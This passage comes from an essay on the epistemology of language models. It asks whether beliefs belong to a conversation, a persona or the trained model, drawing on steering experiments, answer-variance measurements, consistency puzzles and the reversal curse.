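Beckmann and Butlin add that the written text is not the only thing connecting the parts of a conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that its attention heads draw on later. In a preliminary experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as Aura and shifted the results stored from the model's own turns towards the assistant, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original stored results and a "language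 model" every time with the altered ones.

Treating each conversation as a separate knower also deals easily with conflicting testimony. Suppose two users talk to Aura and give it credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event. If each conversation has its own knower, the two knowers just disagree with each other. If Aura is one mind across all conversations, it may believe both accounts. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules out such a mind. They imagine it with many branches, and compare its conflicting beliefs to those a person holds at different times.

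### Different reasoning, different estimates

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the course of a particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each of the three tasks in their main experiment and gave them to DeepSeek V3.2 and a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. The main experiment had found that one estimated belief per case predicted many of a capable model's answers. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without having to give a number. The researchers then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability.

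About half the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning the model had followed. If the probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, the typical answer would vary by about 7 points between pieces of reasoning, and answers that followed the same piece would also vary by about 7 points.

These results fit the idea that a conversation can develop its own belief, but we can explain them without a separate knower for each conversation. A doctor who thinks through a difficult case twice may reach different estimates, and we would say that she had changed her mind. The proportion also doesn't measure how large the differences are. A model whose estimates ranged only from 38 to 42 per cent could produce the same proportion as one whose estimates ranged from 10 to 70 per cent.

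A belief estimated from one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after a different piece. We would expect this, because the conversations shared both the model's weights and the details of the case.

### Conversations that begin identically

Experimenters usually ask the two versions of a question in separate conversations. If every conversation has its own knower, no knower contradicts itself, because each answers only one question. This defence is too easy, since no pair of answers from separate conversations could count against it.

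Treating the conversation as the knower does not remove the inconsistency, because two new conversations with the same model and settings are identical until the user types something. Suppose one answers yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the other answers no to "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" Apart from the randomness of sampling, each would have given the other's answer if the user had asked the other's question. Both conversations therefore began with the same conflicting dispositions, which a unified knower would not have.

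Beckmann and Butlin mention the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer called Chanda at once and erase his memory every day. If two copies gave different answers to the Canberra questions first thing in the morning, we would suspect that Chanda's answer depends on the wording, because both copies began the day with the same beliefs about Australia.

The defence works better once conversations have diverged. If one user has pasted in an old atlas and another a new one, the two conversations may give different answers about a border, as two people who had read those atlases would. The same applies if the model has reached different conclusions by reasoning, or adopted different personas, in the two conversations.

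Contradictions within one conversation need another explanation. If the model has changed from the assistant to Aura, we could say that one mind has replaced another. Beckmann and Butlin take this view seriously but admit that it has a drawback, because the new persona can still draw on everything stored under the old one. Congdon notes that a single instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and doubts that we can learn much about a system's psychology from beliefs so easily reversed. If a model contradicts itself when answering two plain questions, with no sign of a change of character, there is no independent reason to divide the conversation between two knowers.

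### No author knows only one direction

None of these bearers explains the reversal curse. An author who writes that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed it, so a model that imitated such an author well would answer the question in both directions. Disagreement among authors doesn't explain it either, since every training sentence about Barrington states the same fact, and a vote would be unanimous whichever way someone asked the question.

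Betz and Richardson's experiment was not designed to detect this problem. The authors in the experiment could state each comparison in either direction, and their texts included pairs such as "A is taller than B" and "B is shorter than A". If these authors had always named certain people first, the same set-up could have tested whether a model fails on reversed questions even when all its authors agree.

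Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in base models and with invented people, where it can't be explained by a character withholding facts to protect someone's privacy. A character's poor memory can't explain it either, because a person with a gap like Jack's for nearly every fact, always in the direction that the training text left out, would be unlike anyone who wrote that text.

The missing entry in the access table belongs to the trained model, because every new conversation starts with the same gap, whichever character answers, and all these conversations and characters share the model's weights. Treating the conversation as the knower still describes part of the pattern, since a capable model can reverse a fact once someone has stated it in the chat.
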